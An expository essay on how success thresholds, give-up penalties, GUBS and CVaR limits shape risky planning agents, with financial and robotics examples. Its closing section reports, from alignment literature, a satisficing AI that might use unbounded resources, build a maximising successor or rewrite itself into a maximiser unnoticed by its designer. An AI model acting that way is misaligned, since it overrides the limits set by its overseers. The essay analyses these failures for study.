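These methods were developed to handle dead ends, which are states from which the agent can't reach the goal. In a stochastic shortest path problem, the standard model of planning towards a goal, each action has a positive cost, and the agent minimises its expected total cost until it reaches the goal. If a run enters a dead end, its costs add up forever. So if every policy has some chance of entering a dead end, every policy has an infinite expected cost. Expected cost then doesn't distinguish a policy that succeeds 99.9% of the time from one that succeeds 1%.

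Assigning zero cost to dead ends keeps average costs finite, but it can favour plans that usually fail. *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) gives an example in which one plan succeeds 95% of the time at an average cost of 1.1. Another succeeds 5% of the time, but its first action has a cost of −1, so its average cost is −0.9. An agent that minimises expected cost would choose the second plan.

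*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) argues that the right remedy depends on what failure means. Someone who misses a concert in another city loses the price of the ticket, so the loss is finite. Climbers on Mount Everest may die if they fail, and they would put success ahead of any saving. The main proposals account for the cost of failed runs as follows.

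| Criterion | What the agent does | What it counts on a failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Success first, failed runs free | Maximises the probability of success, then minimises the average cost of successful runs | Nothing |
| Minimum cost given maximum probability | Maximises the probability of success, then minimises average cost over all runs | Costs until the goal is out of reach |
| Give-up penalty | Minimises expected cost, and may pay $D$ to stop | Costs so far, plus $D$ |
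| GUBS | Maximises a utility that includes a bonus for success | A limited loss of utility, and no bonus |

### Expensive runs look better as failures

The average cost of a successful run is

$$\mathbb{E}[C\mid\text{success}]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[C\,\mathbf{1}(\text{success})]}{\Pr(\text{success})}.$$

Suppose the courier company that serves the mountain village minimises its average cost per successful delivery, with the same weather and prices as before. Because only successful deliveries count, if a delivery costs more than this average, the company lowers the average by making that delivery fail.

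| When it delivers | Success | Cost per successful delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 100% | 2.40 |
| Every day except in storms | 98% | 1.43 |
| Fair and rainy days | 95% | 1.16 |
| Fair days only | 90% | 1.00 |

With no threshold, the company delivers only in fair weather. A 95% threshold makes it deliver in rain too, so the threshold helps in this case.

Skipping a delivery at least saves the company money. But if the company sent a van into the storm, spent 40 and turned back, it would get the same score as if the van had stayed at home, even if the van had run someone over on the trip.

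### The doubling-risk loop

When the agent collects rewards instead of costs, the incentive to gamble can be unlimited. *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2017) describes a loop in which the agent can either go straight to the goal, for no reward, or play a round. Each round earns 1 and has a 50% chance of ending in permanent failure. If the agent survives, it faces the same choice again.

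An agent that plans to play $n$ rounds and then go to the goal succeeds with probability $1/2^n$, and every successful run has earned exactly $n$. Its average reward on successful runs is therefore

$$\frac{n\cdot 2^{-n}}{2^{-n}}=n.$$

Ten rounds score 10 and succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. Twenty rounds score 20 and succeed about once in a million. There is no best plan, because one more round always raises the score. (An agent that plays forever never succeeds, so its average is undefined.)

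Dividing by the probability of success causes this. If the agent lost its earnings when it failed, its expected reward would be $n/2^n$, which is never more than 0.5, and it would stop after one or two rounds.

Baier and colleagues mostly have worst-case analysis in mind, such as finding the longest average time a program could take if it finishes at all. They don't recommend the average as a goal for an agent. They also show that the score has a limit if the loop is only part of a larger problem. Suppose that half of all runs skip the loop and reach the goal with a fixed reward $r$, while the other half enter it. The average over successful runs is then

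$$r+\frac{n-r}{2^n+1},$$

which is highest at $n=r+2$. If $r$ is 10, an agent in the loop does best by playing 12 rounds, although it then fails 4,095 times out of 4,096. Going straight to the goal would guarantee success but add many runs with a reward of zero, and the average would fall from about 10 to 5. A success worth less than the average is worse for the agent's score than a failure.

The agent in the loop can no longer earn $r$, but $r$ still determines how much risk it takes. Similarly, the right action in Haviv's example depended on a region the agent could no longer enter.

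### How a threshold limits the loop

Now suppose the agent starts in the loop and must succeed with probability at least $p$. It can play $n$ rounds only if $2^{-n}\ge p$, so

$$n\le\log_2(1/p).$$

At $p=0.1$ the limit is 3.3, so the agent plays three rounds and succeeds 12.5% of the time. A fourth round would cut this to 6.25%. At $p=0.95$ the limit is 0.07, so the agent can't play any rounds and goes straight to the goal.

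The agent would gain little by randomising. With a 95% threshold, it could play one round on a tenth of its runs, which would raise its average reward on successful runs to about 0.05. With a threshold of $p$, no mixture of plans can raise that average above $\log_2(1/p)$, because a plan that succeeds with probability $x$ has an expected reward of $x\log_2(1/x)$, which is concave in $x$.

So the threshold restrains this agent, whereas the VaR limit made the worst losses larger for Basak and Shapiro's investor. But a low threshold restrains the agent only weakly. At $p=0.1$, it fails seven times out of eight, even though it could have succeeded every time.

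### Putting success first

Teichteil-Königsbuch, like Kolobov and colleagues, proposes a stricter rule. The agent first finds the highest possible probability of success, then picks, from the policies that achieve it, the one whose successful runs have the lowest average cost. Under this rule, the agent in the loop plays no rounds and the courier company delivers every day, because neither may lower its probability of success to improve its average cost.

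Kolobov and colleagues' method has two stages. Let $P^*(s)$ be the highest probability of reaching the goal from state $s$. The planner computes $P^*$ for every state and discards any action that would lower it. It then replaces each transition probability with

$$\frac{P(s,a,s')\,P^*(s')}{P^*(s)},$$

which is the probability of moving to $s'$ given that the run eventually succeeds. Dead ends have $P^*=0$, so they disappear from the problem, and an ordinary planner can minimise cost in what remains. The finished policy contains no instructions for an agent in a dead end.

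The severity of failures still has no effect on the agent's choice, as a test by Teichteil-Königsbuch shows. An agent crosses a grid by one of two routes, each with two doors. Each time it goes through a door, there is a 0.25 probability that the goal disappears and every later move carries a surcharge, which is 1 on one route and 3 on the other. Both routes are equally likely to succeed, but the one with the larger surcharge costs less when the agent succeeds. The agent therefore takes that route under the success-first rule, while planners that count every run, with later costs discounted, take the route with the smaller surcharge.

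Teichteil-Königsbuch presents this as an advantage of the rule, because it minimises the cost of successful runs. That is reasonable if the surcharges are only part of the model, but not if they represent harm. In a second version of the grid, the route with the higher-cost failures is also more likely to succeed. The planners that count costs on every run then accept a lower chance of success to reduce the cost of failures.

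The other objection is that an agent that puts success first may accept an arbitrarily large increase in cost for an arbitrarily small increase in the probability of success, as Freire and Delgado (2017) prove in *GUBS*. In their example, a person wants to cross a river above a waterfall. She can walk upstream and swim, which is safer the further she walks, or walk 10,000 metres to a bridge. If she puts success first, she always walks to the bridge, even though she could walk most of the way and swim with almost no risk.

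### Counting the cost of failed runs

Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux (2017), in *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, also maximise the probability of success first, but then minimise average cost over all runs, including failed ones. They count a failed run's costs up to the point where the goal becomes unreachable. If the courier's van incurs a cost of 40 in a storm before it gets stuck, that cost now counts. Any damage the van does afterwards still doesn't count, and neither would the surcharges in Teichteil-Königsbuch's grid, which begin only once the goal is unreachable.

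Counting costs only on successful runs also makes early failure attractive, because an agent that gives up avoids the cost of finishing. This doesn't matter if the agent puts success ahead of reducing costs, but under a 95% success threshold it would abandon its costliest runs, as the courier company did.

*Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) combines a 5% failure limit with each way of counting costs. A simulated robot has to reach a goal quickly, despite random steering errors, without hitting the outer wall or either of two obstacles. It can take a slow, safe route or a quick, risky one. In one test, hitting the wall costs 100 per time step, while hitting an obstacle costs 1. Otsubo ran each policy 100,000 times.

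| Policy | Average cost of successful runs | Obstacle crashes | Wall crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success first, failed runs free | 19.34 | 15 | 0 |
| Success first, failed runs counted | 19.33 | 17 | 0 |
| 5% failure limit, failed runs free | 16.09 | 2,692 | 264 |
| 5% failure limit, failed runs counted | 16.28 | 3,083 | 0 |

Lowering the required success rate from the highest possible to 95% reduces the cost of successful runs by about 17% and makes crashes far more common. When the costs of failed runs aren't counted, some of these crashes are into the wall. The robot hit the wall 279 times when a wall crash cost no more than any other crash. Making a wall crash 100 times as costly changed almost nothing, because that cost wasn't counted.

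When costs on failed runs are counted, the robot avoids the wall completely. Otsubo's calculation includes the first time step after a crash, which is enough to distinguish the two kinds of crash. The robot crashes slightly more often, 3,083 times instead of 2,956, but every crash is the less severe kind, and the cost of its successful runs is only 1% higher. Both policies meet the 5% limit, so the difference in severity comes entirely from whether costs on failed runs are counted.

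### Paying a fixed price to give up

Kolobov and colleagues' other proposal suits the concert-goer. The agent may stop at any time by paying a penalty $D$, so the lowest expected cost from a state is

$$J(s)=\min\Big\{D,\ \min_a\Big[c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')J(s')\Big]\Big\}.$$

Letting the agent give up in any state for a penalty of $D$ keeps every expected cost finite, and standard planning algorithms can solve the problem. It also avoids a problem that would arise if $D$ were charged only in dead ends. A state with a small chance of success could then have a higher expected cost than a dead end, and the agent would prefer certain failure.

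The penalty works like the earlier bonus for success, with $D$ as the value of succeeding. Kolobov and colleagues give an example in which a risky action costs 1 and succeeds half the time, while a safe action costs 3 and always succeeds. With $D=4$, the risky action costs $1+0.5\times4=3$ on average, the same as the safe action, so the agent is indifferent between a 50% and a 100% chance of success. It prefers the risky action if $D$ is smaller and the safe one if $D$ is larger.

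They prove that, for any given problem, a large enough $D$ leads to the same policies as putting success first. In their tests on two sets of standard planning problems, $D=500$ was always enough, and the planner ran at least ten times faster than one that put success first directly. But Freire and Delgado prove that no single $D$ works for every problem. Suppose one plan costs 1,000 and succeeds 90% of the time, and another costs 1 and succeeds 89% of the time. The agent prefers the more reliable plan only if $D$ is above 99,900.

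The penalty also stops the doubling-risk loop. Suppose the agent keeps what it earns in each round but pays $D$ if it fails. It expects to earn $2(1-2^{-n})$ from $n$ rounds and fails with probability $1-2^{-n}$, so its expected score is

$$(2-D)(1-2^{-n}).$$

If $D$ is above 2, it does best by not playing at all.

However, a single penalty treats all failures alike. Because the agent can always stop and incur the penalty $D$, it never expects to lose more than $D$ from any point onwards, which is a form of limited liability. If $D$ is 500, an agent that might cause 1,000,000 of damage in a dead end plans as though the damage were 500. A designer could set different penalties for different failures, but would then have to estimate how bad each one is.

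### A fixed bonus for reaching the goal

GUBS, short for Goals with Utility-Based Semantics, is Freire and Delgado's attempt to give success priority without paying any price for it. It starts from two axioms about single runs. Write $(C,g)$ for a run that reaches the goal at total cost $C$, and $(C,\neg g)$ for one that doesn't. For any costs $C$ and $C'$,

$$(C,g)\succ(C',\neg g),\qquad\text{and}\qquad (C,g)\succ(C',g)\ \text{ if } C<C'.$$

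So the agent prefers any success to any failure, and a cheaper success to a more expensive one. It then maximises the expected value of

$$U=u(C)+K\,\mathbf{1}(\text{goal}),$$

where $u$ falls as cost rises but stays between $U_{\min}$ and $U_{\max}$. If the bonus $K$ is larger than $U_{\max}-U_{\min}$, the agent satisfies both axioms, because no saving can make up for missing the goal on a given run.

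A policy is a gamble over runs, so the agent can still give up some probability of success to save money. Freire and Delgado show that it prefers a policy with success probability $P'$ to a more reliable one with probability $P$ only if

$$\frac{P'}{P}>\frac{K}{U_{\max}-U_{\min}+K}.$$

Suppose $u$ ranges from 0 to 1. To beat a policy that always succeeds, another policy must succeed more than half the time with $K=1$ and more than 95% of the time with $K=19$. In the example with success rates of 90% and 89%, any $K$ above 89 guarantees that the agent picks the more reliable plan, whatever the two plans cost.

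Crispino, Freire and Delgado (2023), in *GUBS criterion*, call this kind of guarantee "α-strong probability-to-goal priority". The agent may prefer one policy to another only if the first policy's probability of success is at least α times the second's. They illustrate it in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion* with a traveller who has to reach an airport by 11 pm. Leaving home now, at 11 am, succeeds with probability 0.999, and leaving in two hours succeeds with probability 0.998. An agent that puts success first must leave now. With α set to 0.998, a GUBS agent may leave at either time, but it can't stay at home.

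Here, α sets the minimum success probability as a fraction of the best available plan's, rather than as an absolute threshold. If the best plan succeeds 40% of the time, an α of 0.95 allows any plan that succeeds at least 38% of the time, whereas no plan would meet an absolute threshold of 95%.

Unfortunately, the limits on $u$ also make the agent risk-seeking about large costs, because a function that keeps falling as cost rises but never drops below a fixed level has to flatten out. With $u(C)=e^{-0.1C}$, which Freire and Delgado use in their experiments, a guaranteed cost of 10 has a utility of 0.37. An even chance of a cost of 0 or 20 has an expected utility of 0.57, so the agent prefers the gamble.

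The agent's attitude also changes as its costs accumulate. In *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019) prove that, for the exponential version, the best policy puts success first once total cost passes a certain level. With the function above, an agent that has incurred a cost of 50 has only 0.007 of utility left to lose through further costs. If $K$ is just above 1, it will accept any further cost to raise its chance of success by 0.7 percentage points.

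GUBS distinguishes between failures only weakly. Its axioms include no comparison between two failures. If two failed runs end at finite costs, the formula gives the one with the higher cost a lower score. But in a standard stochastic shortest path problem, a failed run accumulates cost forever, so all failures have the same infinite cost. In the exponential version, Freire and colleagues assign a value of 0 to every run that misses the goal.

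Even if failed runs end, a failure that costs 50 scores only 0.007 more than one that costs a million. If the designer includes harm in the cost, the first axiom ranks a harmful success above a harmless failure. A van that could complete its delivery only by driving through the street market would do so, because under GUBS a delivery with 500 units of damage scores higher than stopping with none.

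## Does CVaR remove the incentive?

Under a success threshold, an agent can make its failures worse without penalty. A limit on Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst cases, such as the worst 5%, mostly removes this freedom. The delivery robot's reckless plan meets the 95% threshold but has a 5% CVaR of 1,000, so a cap of 1 rules it out and the robot takes the fast plan. But because CVaR is an average, the limit allows enormous losses if they are rare enough. An agent that gives little weight to enormous losses can sometimes use this to escape the limit completely.

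### What the formula counts

Rockafellar and Uryasev wrote CVaR as the result of a minimisation:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\delta(L)=\min_s\Big\{s+\frac{1}{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(L-s)^+\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $(L-s)^+$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds $s$, or zero if it doesn't. The VaR is always one of the values of $s$ that give the minimum. For the robot's fast plan the VaR is 0, so the formula gives $0+20\times0.04\times1=0.8$, the same figure as before.

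An agent that minimises CVaR chooses its policy and $s$ together. At the best value of $s$, harm below $s$ adds nothing to the agent's score, and each unit of harm above $s$ counts $1/\delta$ times, or 20 times for a 5% tail, however much harm the run has already done. The agent is therefore risk-neutral about harm above $s$. Once a run is above $s$, one certain extra unit of harm is as bad as a 1% chance of 100 extra units. By contrast, an agent with a success threshold is penalised for crossing the threshold but not for any further harm.

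The van in the earlier example drove through a street market after every traffic jam. Jams occur on 5% of runs and cause 11 damage, and driving through the market causes another 500. The 5% CVaR is 11 if the van always stops after a jam and 511 if it always drives on, so a cap of 11 makes it stop every time. With a cap of 20, a van that can randomise would drive on after 1.8% of jams, because $11+0.018\times500=20$.

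Indifference below $s$ can also be harmful. If the van did 11 damage on every clear day as well, its CVaR would still be 11, even though its average damage would rise from 0.55 to 11. A designer who cares about ordinary harm as well as the worst cases needs a separate limit on the average.

### Rare and enormous losses

Suppose harmful runs have a total probability below 5% and all other runs do no harm. The minimum is then at $s=0$, and the 5% CVaR is the expected harm multiplied by 20. Capping the CVaR at 1 therefore caps expected harm at 0.05. This allows a harm of 1 on one run in 20, a harm of 1,000 on one run in 20,000, or a harm of 1,000,000 on one run in 20 million.

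The cap gives the agent no reason to prefer any of these harms over the others, including the rarest and largest, so the agent chooses between them using its second objective. The fast plan uses only 0.8 of the robot's cap of 1. If the robot can randomise, it uses the remaining 0.2 by following the reckless plan about once in 5,000 runs, because that plan saves 2 more. As a result, it crashes about once in 100,000 deliveries.

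This is a sensible trade if a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a late parcel and harm adds up across deliveries. It is harder to defend if the largest harm is irreversible, or if nobody knows its size to within a factor of ten.

It is also hard to check whether a plan meets the cap. A test of 1,000 runs would miss a one-in-20,000 failure about 95% of the time, and the measured CVaR would then be 0 instead of 1.

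### Combining CVaR with other limits

A designer can use a CVaR limit alongside a success threshold. Křetínský and Meggendorfer study Markov decision processes with combined requirements on average payoff, VaR and CVaR. If the requirements concern a single kind of payoff, a planner can solve the problem in polynomial time, so the computation stays manageable as the problem grows. Their method for reaching targets of different values tries each possible payoff as the VaR. For each one, it solves a linear program (a standard optimisation problem) that separates the worst fraction of runs from the rest.

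In one example, an agent can take a sure payoff of 5 or a gamble that pays 10 with probability 90% and otherwise nothing. The agent's average payoff must be at least 6, and its average over the worst 5% of cases must be at least 2. The sure payoff fails the first requirement, and the gamble fails the second because its worst 5% of cases all pay nothing. But an agent that gambles one time in four meets both. It averages 6 overall and 2.5 over its worst 5% of cases, half of which pay nothing and half of which pay 5.

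So even with a CVaR limit, an agent may have to gamble to meet a requirement on its average. If the only requirement is on CVaR, randomising never helps and can hurt. For example, the sure payoff and the gamble each average 5 over the worst 20% of cases. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between them, that average falls to 3.75, because the worst 20% now includes every run where the gamble pays nothing and none where it pays 10.

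Planning becomes much harder with separate CVaR limits on several kinds of payoff, such as injuries and property damage. Křetínský and Meggendorfer show that this problem is NP-hard, because the limits can force the agent to commit to one option at each of many choices instead of mixing them.

### After a bad start

The worst 5% of runs judged from the start usually differ from the worst 5% judged from a later point, so a CVaR limit set at the start is time inconsistent, like the limits on averages discussed earlier.

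For example, every run with a jam is in the van's 5% tail. After a jam, a van that follows its original plan minimises its average further damage and no longer gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Suppose it must choose between a certain 10 units of further damage and a 1% chance of 900. Measured from the start of the run, the certain damage gives a CVaR of 21 and the gamble gives 20, so the original plan includes the gamble. If the van recalculated its 5% CVaR after the jam, the certain damage would give 10 and the gamble 180, so it would choose the certain damage. A CVaR agent that follows its original plan therefore becomes less cautious after a bad start but, unlike an agent with a success threshold, still counts all further harm.

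To plan correctly, an algorithm must track something besides the current state. It can track the total loss so far, which works but may require very many states. Many researchers instead tracked the risk level, which for the van rises from 5% to 100% after a jam. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows that this method can choose the wrong policy, however finely it divides the risk levels.

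In their counterexample, rewards replace losses and the agent maximises its average over the worst half of cases. It starts in one of two states with equal probability. One state simply pays 10. In the other, the agent can accept 0 or take a gamble that loses 50 with probability 40% and wins 100 otherwise. If it declines the gamble, its worst half of cases averages 0. If it gambles, the worst half contains all the losses of 50, which make up 20% of runs, and the rest pay 10, so the average is

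$$\frac{0.2\times(-50)+0.3\times10}{0.5}=-14 .$$

The best possible score is therefore 0, but the method computes 4.

The error comes from another way of writing CVaR, as the average reward when an imaginary opponent changes the probabilities to hurt the agent, multiplying each by at most $1/\delta$. The method finds the agent's best action for each possible change, and then the opponent's best change. This lets the agent see the opponent's move before it acts, which isn't possible in the real problem. Under the change that gives 4, the gamble and the sure 0 tie, so the method could choose the gamble, whose true score is −14.

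Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, prove that the method's score for a policy is never below the policy's true CVaR of rewards, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. They also give a problem in which no single policy of this type is best for every starting risk level, so they recommend training a separate policy for the level that matters.

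Hau and colleagues prove that a similar method does work for VaR. Planning correctly is therefore easier for VaR, which ignores severity.

### Learning from the worst runs

CVaR creates a different problem for an agent that learns by trial and error. The standard approach runs the current policy many times, keeps the worst 5% of runs, and adjusts the policy to improve them. It discards the other 95%, including any runs in which the agent found a good strategy. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this "blindness to success".

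They demonstrate it with a maze in which reaching the target earns 16 points and each step deducts 1, up to a maximum of 32. The shortest route crosses a zone where a guard is present on 20% of runs and deducts 32 points on average. That route has the best average score, but a longer route around the zone gives the best results in the worst 5% of runs. The standard learner never finds the longer route. It learns only from its worst runs, which are those where it met the guard or failed to reach the target, so it never learns from a run that took the longer route.

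Learning can also stop completely if more than 5% of runs tie for the worst score. A small change to the policy then makes no difference to the tail, so the learner has no signal for which way to adjust. In the maze, up to 90% of runs reached neither the target nor the guard and tied in this way. Greenberg and colleagues show that if a quarter of runs tie and the learner trains on 400 runs at a time, its chance of escaping this state within a million training steps is below one in 10 million.

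Their remedy is to learn from all runs at first and gradually narrow the focus to the worst ones, while sampling dangerous conditions more often than they naturally occur. In tests on the maze, simulated driving and the allocation of computer servers, this improved both tail and average results compared with the standard CVaR method.

A CVaR limit can't produce safe and rewarding behaviour if the task gives the agent no way to achieve it. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) examines 38 training runs of simulated agents that navigate among dense hazards, using four families of methods for enforcing constraints. It measures both average cost and average cost over the worst 10% of runs, and finds policies that meet their average limit even though a few runs go far over it. It also tests whether agents can control the tail in four navigation tasks and four locomotion tasks. Agents could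 do this when they were able to produce runs that were reliably both safe and rewarding. In the navigation tasks, safe runs either earned little or were too rare to bring down the cost of the worst 10%.

Researchers have also used CVaR to train language models. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce responses that score well on average according to a model of people's preferences. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) instead trains on the worst responses, to reduce rare but serious toxic or negative outputs. It applies this method to GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J in three text-generation settings. It argues against average limits because they allow the safety compensation described earlier and require a separate model to score harm. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) optimises a version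 of Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, with rewards in place of losses.

Other methods replace the limit on average cost. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF uses a probabilistic safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the distribution of costs rather than only its average.

All of these methods measure how bad a response is by its score. If the scoring model gives a rude reply and dangerous medical advice the same low score, CVaR treats them as equally bad, as a threshold would.

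### An agent that barely minds extreme losses

So far, the agent's own preferences have mattered little, because harm counted toward the CVaR limit whether or not the agent cared about it. Armstrong and Brigo prove in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (2017) that this protection can fail completely. Their paper is about traders and uses CVaR's financial name, expected shortfall.

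The trader's preferences follow a pattern that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described. A standard version gives a gain of $x$ a utility of $x^\gamma$ and a loss of $x$ a utility of $-\lambda x^\gamma$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The curve is S-shaped because each additional unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. The trader therefore avoids risk when choosing between gains but seeks it when choosing between losses, and would rather take an even chance of losing 100 than lose 50 for certain.

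These preferences need not be irrational, because a trader with limited liability also stops caring about further losses once his loss is large enough. The theorem covers both cases because it requires only that, for large losses, the trader's utility stays above $-c\,|x|^\eta$ for some constant $c$ and some $\eta$ between 0 and 1, so that his displeasure grows more slowly than the loss.

Armstrong and Brigo also assume a complete market and state prices with no upper limit. By the theorem, the highest expected utility the trader can approach is then the same with or without a limit on expected shortfall. It is as high as his utility function goes, as if he could choose any gain for certain.

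The proof builds a payoff with two values. The trader loses $K$ in the states with the highest state prices, a set with very small probability $\varepsilon$, and gains $G$ in every other state.

1. The shortfall limit says that the average loss over the worst $\delta$ of cases may not exceed $d$. The trader makes $K$ as large as this permits:

$$K=\frac{\delta d+(\delta-\varepsilon)G}{\varepsilon}.$$

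As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, $K$ grows without limit, but $\varepsilon K$ stays close to $\delta(d+G)$.

2. By promising to pay $K$ in the chosen states, the trader raises money today. Ignoring interest, the amount is $\varepsilon K$ times the average state price in those states. Since $\varepsilon K$ hardly changes and the average state price grows without limit, he eventually raises enough to pay for the gain $G$ in all the other states.

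3. The loss reduces his expected utility by at most $\varepsilon\,c\,K^\eta=c\,\varepsilon^{1-\eta}(\varepsilon K)^\eta$, which shrinks to zero.

His expected utility therefore approaches the utility of a guaranteed gain of $G$. Since $G$ can be any amount, he can get as close as he likes to the maximum of his utility function.

The table shows this for a trader who has no money of his own and wants a gain of 10. His average result over the worst 5% of cases must not be a loss, which is a very strict limit. A loss of $K$ reduces his utility by $\sqrt{K}$. The market follows the standard Black–Scholes model over one year, with an interest rate of zero and a stock whose expected return is half its volatility.

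| Probability of the loss | Size of the loss | Money raised | Expected utility lost | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,990 | 3.2 | 0.0071 | 2,490 |
| 1 in 1 million | 499,990 | 5.3 | 0.00071 | 250,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 50 million | 8.0 | 0.000071 | 25 million |
| 1 in 10 billion | 5 billion | 11.5 | 0.0000071 | 2.5 billion |

In the last row, the trader raises 11.5 and needs only 10 to pay for his gain. He has a nearly certain profit with no investment and an expected shortfall of zero. He can multiply the position by a million and its expected shortfall will still be zero. Armstrong and colleagues describe a later, more general result about coherent risk measures, a family that includes expected shortfall. A one-off limit on any such measure fails to restrain a trader with limited liability exactly when the market offers a payoff with no cost, no measured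 risk and some chance of a gain.

The limit fails to remove an incentive the trader already has. It doesn't create that incentive, because he can do equally well without the limit.

### When the trader's method fails

The method doesn't work for a trader who counts losses in full. With the payoffs in the table, the expected loss stays at about 0.5 however rare the loss becomes, so a risk-neutral trader can never ignore it. For a risk-averse trader who penalizes the square of the loss, the position gets worse as the loss gets rarer (last column of the table).

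It also fails if the trader can't raise enough money by taking on rare losses. In the Black–Scholes model, state prices are unbounded as long as the stock's expected return differs from the interest rate. If the two were equal, every state price in the example would be 1, and the trader would raise only about 0.5 in each row. To raise 10, he needs an average state price of about 20, or $1/\delta$ for a 5% tail, in the states where he takes the loss. If no state price were that high, the CVaR limit would restrain him.

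The same condition applies outside finance. To escape its CVaR cap as the trader does, the robot would need a series of plans with rarer and larger crashes, each saving more per unit of expected harm than the last. Nothing in the earlier example suggests that it has such plans. The reckless plan saves 2 more than the fast plan and adds about 50 to expected harm, and following it less often reduces both in proportion. A robot that valued only savings would still use up its cap, but it couldn't escape it.

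Real markets are not complete either, and whoever buys the trader's promise has to believe he could pay 5 billion. Armstrong and Brigo accept that completeness is an idealisation, and they expect outcomes that are infinitely bad in the model to be only very bad in practice. But they argue that risk managers who rely on shortfall limits should explain which features of real markets make those limits effective.

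### Counting larger losses more heavily

Armstrong and Brigo's own remedy is to limit expected utility, using the risk manager's utility function in place of the trader's. The function ignores gains and gives a loss of $x$ a utility of $-x^{\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ greater than 1, so each extra unit of loss counts for more than the one before. The limit then requires

$$\mathbb{E}\big[((-X)^+)^{\gamma}\big]\le B,$$

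where $X$ is the trader's payoff and $B$ is a number that the manager chooses. With $\gamma=2$, this is a cap on the last column of the table, and the trader can't keep making his loss larger and rarer without breaking it.

They prove that this limit restrains the trader under two conditions. First, the average of $\xi^{\gamma/(\gamma-1)}$ must be finite, where $\xi$ is the state price without interest, so very high state prices must be rare enough. Second, no finite budget can bring the trader to the maximum of his utility function. In the Black–Scholes model, with a stock whose expected return differs from the interest rate, both conditions hold for any $\gamma$ above 1 if the trader's utility from gains has no upper limit. Under these conditions, any series of portfolios that pushes the trader's expected utility towards infinity pushes the manager's towards minus infinity.

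The remedy also separates the risks that CVaR treated as equal. A harm of 1,000 on one run in 20,000 has an expected squared harm of 50. A harm of 1,000,000 on one run in 20 million has an expected squared harm of 50,000. Under a cap of 50, the second risk would be acceptable only if its probability fell to one in 20 billion. The designer still permits very large harms if they are rare enough, but the permitted probability falls faster than the harm grows. How much faster depends on $\gamma$, which someone has to choose.

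### Checking the shortfall continuously

The other remedy is the continuous limit described earlier, which works as a cap on how much stock the trader can hold.

Suppose the interest rate is zero, the stock has an expected return of 12% and a volatility of 20%, and the manager allows an expected shortfall of at most 1 at the 1% level over ten trading days. Under Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the trader can hold stock worth at most 9.8.

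The stock's ratio of expected return to volatility must be below 13.3, which is slightly looser than the continuous VaR limit's threshold of 11.6. Trading options can defeat both limits.

### When wealth cannot fall below zero

Armstrong and Brigo's trader needs to be able to lose any amount. Chen and colleagues study a firm that cares only about its surplus over its debts, and its losses are limited because its wealth never falls below zero. They identify this limit as the main difference between the two models. In their model, VaR and expected-loss limits do make the firm default less often, although its creditors still get nothing when it does.

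The second step of the proof fails when there is a floor at zero. To keep raising money as he makes his loss rarer, the trader has to make it larger, but the firm can give up at most everything it would have had in the chosen states. As the probability of those states shrinks to zero, so does the money the firm can raise this way.

Chen and colleagues also calculate which VaR and expected-loss limits are equivalent for this firm when the regulator sets the floor at 90% of its debts. Allowing the firm to finish below the floor 0.5% of the time has the same effect as limiting its expected loss, measured at state prices, to 0.87% of initial wealth. Allowing 5% is equivalent to a limit of 6.82%.

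A firm with plenty of money may meet these limits without changing its plans. In one unusual case, though, a VaR limit makes the firm take more risk than it would without one. The firm has initial wealth of 600, debts of 100 and a floor of 250, and without the limit it would lose everything less than 0.06% of the time. Because default is so unlikely, the limit affects this firm much as it affected Basak and Shapiro's investor.

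## Would a 95% success target make an AI agent safer?

The limits discussed so far are meant to restrain an agent that might fail badly, but AI safety researchers took an interest in success targets because a capable agent might try too hard to succeed. A 95% target allows the agent to stop trying but doesn't force it to.

### Painting one car pink

The standard example comes from *Mild optimization*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia whose AI alignment pages are mostly by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Someone asks a very capable AI to paint one car pink. The AI scores 1 if at least one car ends up pink and 0 otherwise, so it earns nothing extra for a second pink car.

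An AI with the modest goal of making at least one car pink can't be certain that it has succeeded. It maximises its expected score, which is the probability that at least one car is pink, so it will choose a plan with a 99.99% chance of success over one with a 99.9% chance. Suppose each inspection of the paintwork cuts the chance of failure tenfold, so that one inspection gives a 90% chance of success, two give 99% and three give 99.9%. Every further inspection then raises the expected score. The AI might also paint more cars in case something is wrong with the first. If every plan has a slightly better alternative that uses slightly more energy, the AI ends up using all the energy it can get.

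Now let the AI carry out any plan that succeeds with probability at least 95%. Two inspections are enough, and it may stop there.

Yudkowsky objects that this rule permits mild plans without excluding extreme ones. A plan that succeeds 99.999999% of the time also passes, however many resources it uses. So does a plan to build a second AI that maximises the probability of a pink car, or a plan for the first AI to rewrite itself as a maximiser. LessWrong's *Mild Optimization* index lists a 2011 post by Stuart Armstrong (not the Armstrong who writes with Brigo) whose title makes a stronger claim, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. Arbital claims only that an agent that accepts anything good enough would accept either becoming a maximiser or staying as it is.

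Even without rewriting itself, an agent with a list of acceptable plans can choose the highest-ranked one as easily as a random one, and its designer may not notice the difference.

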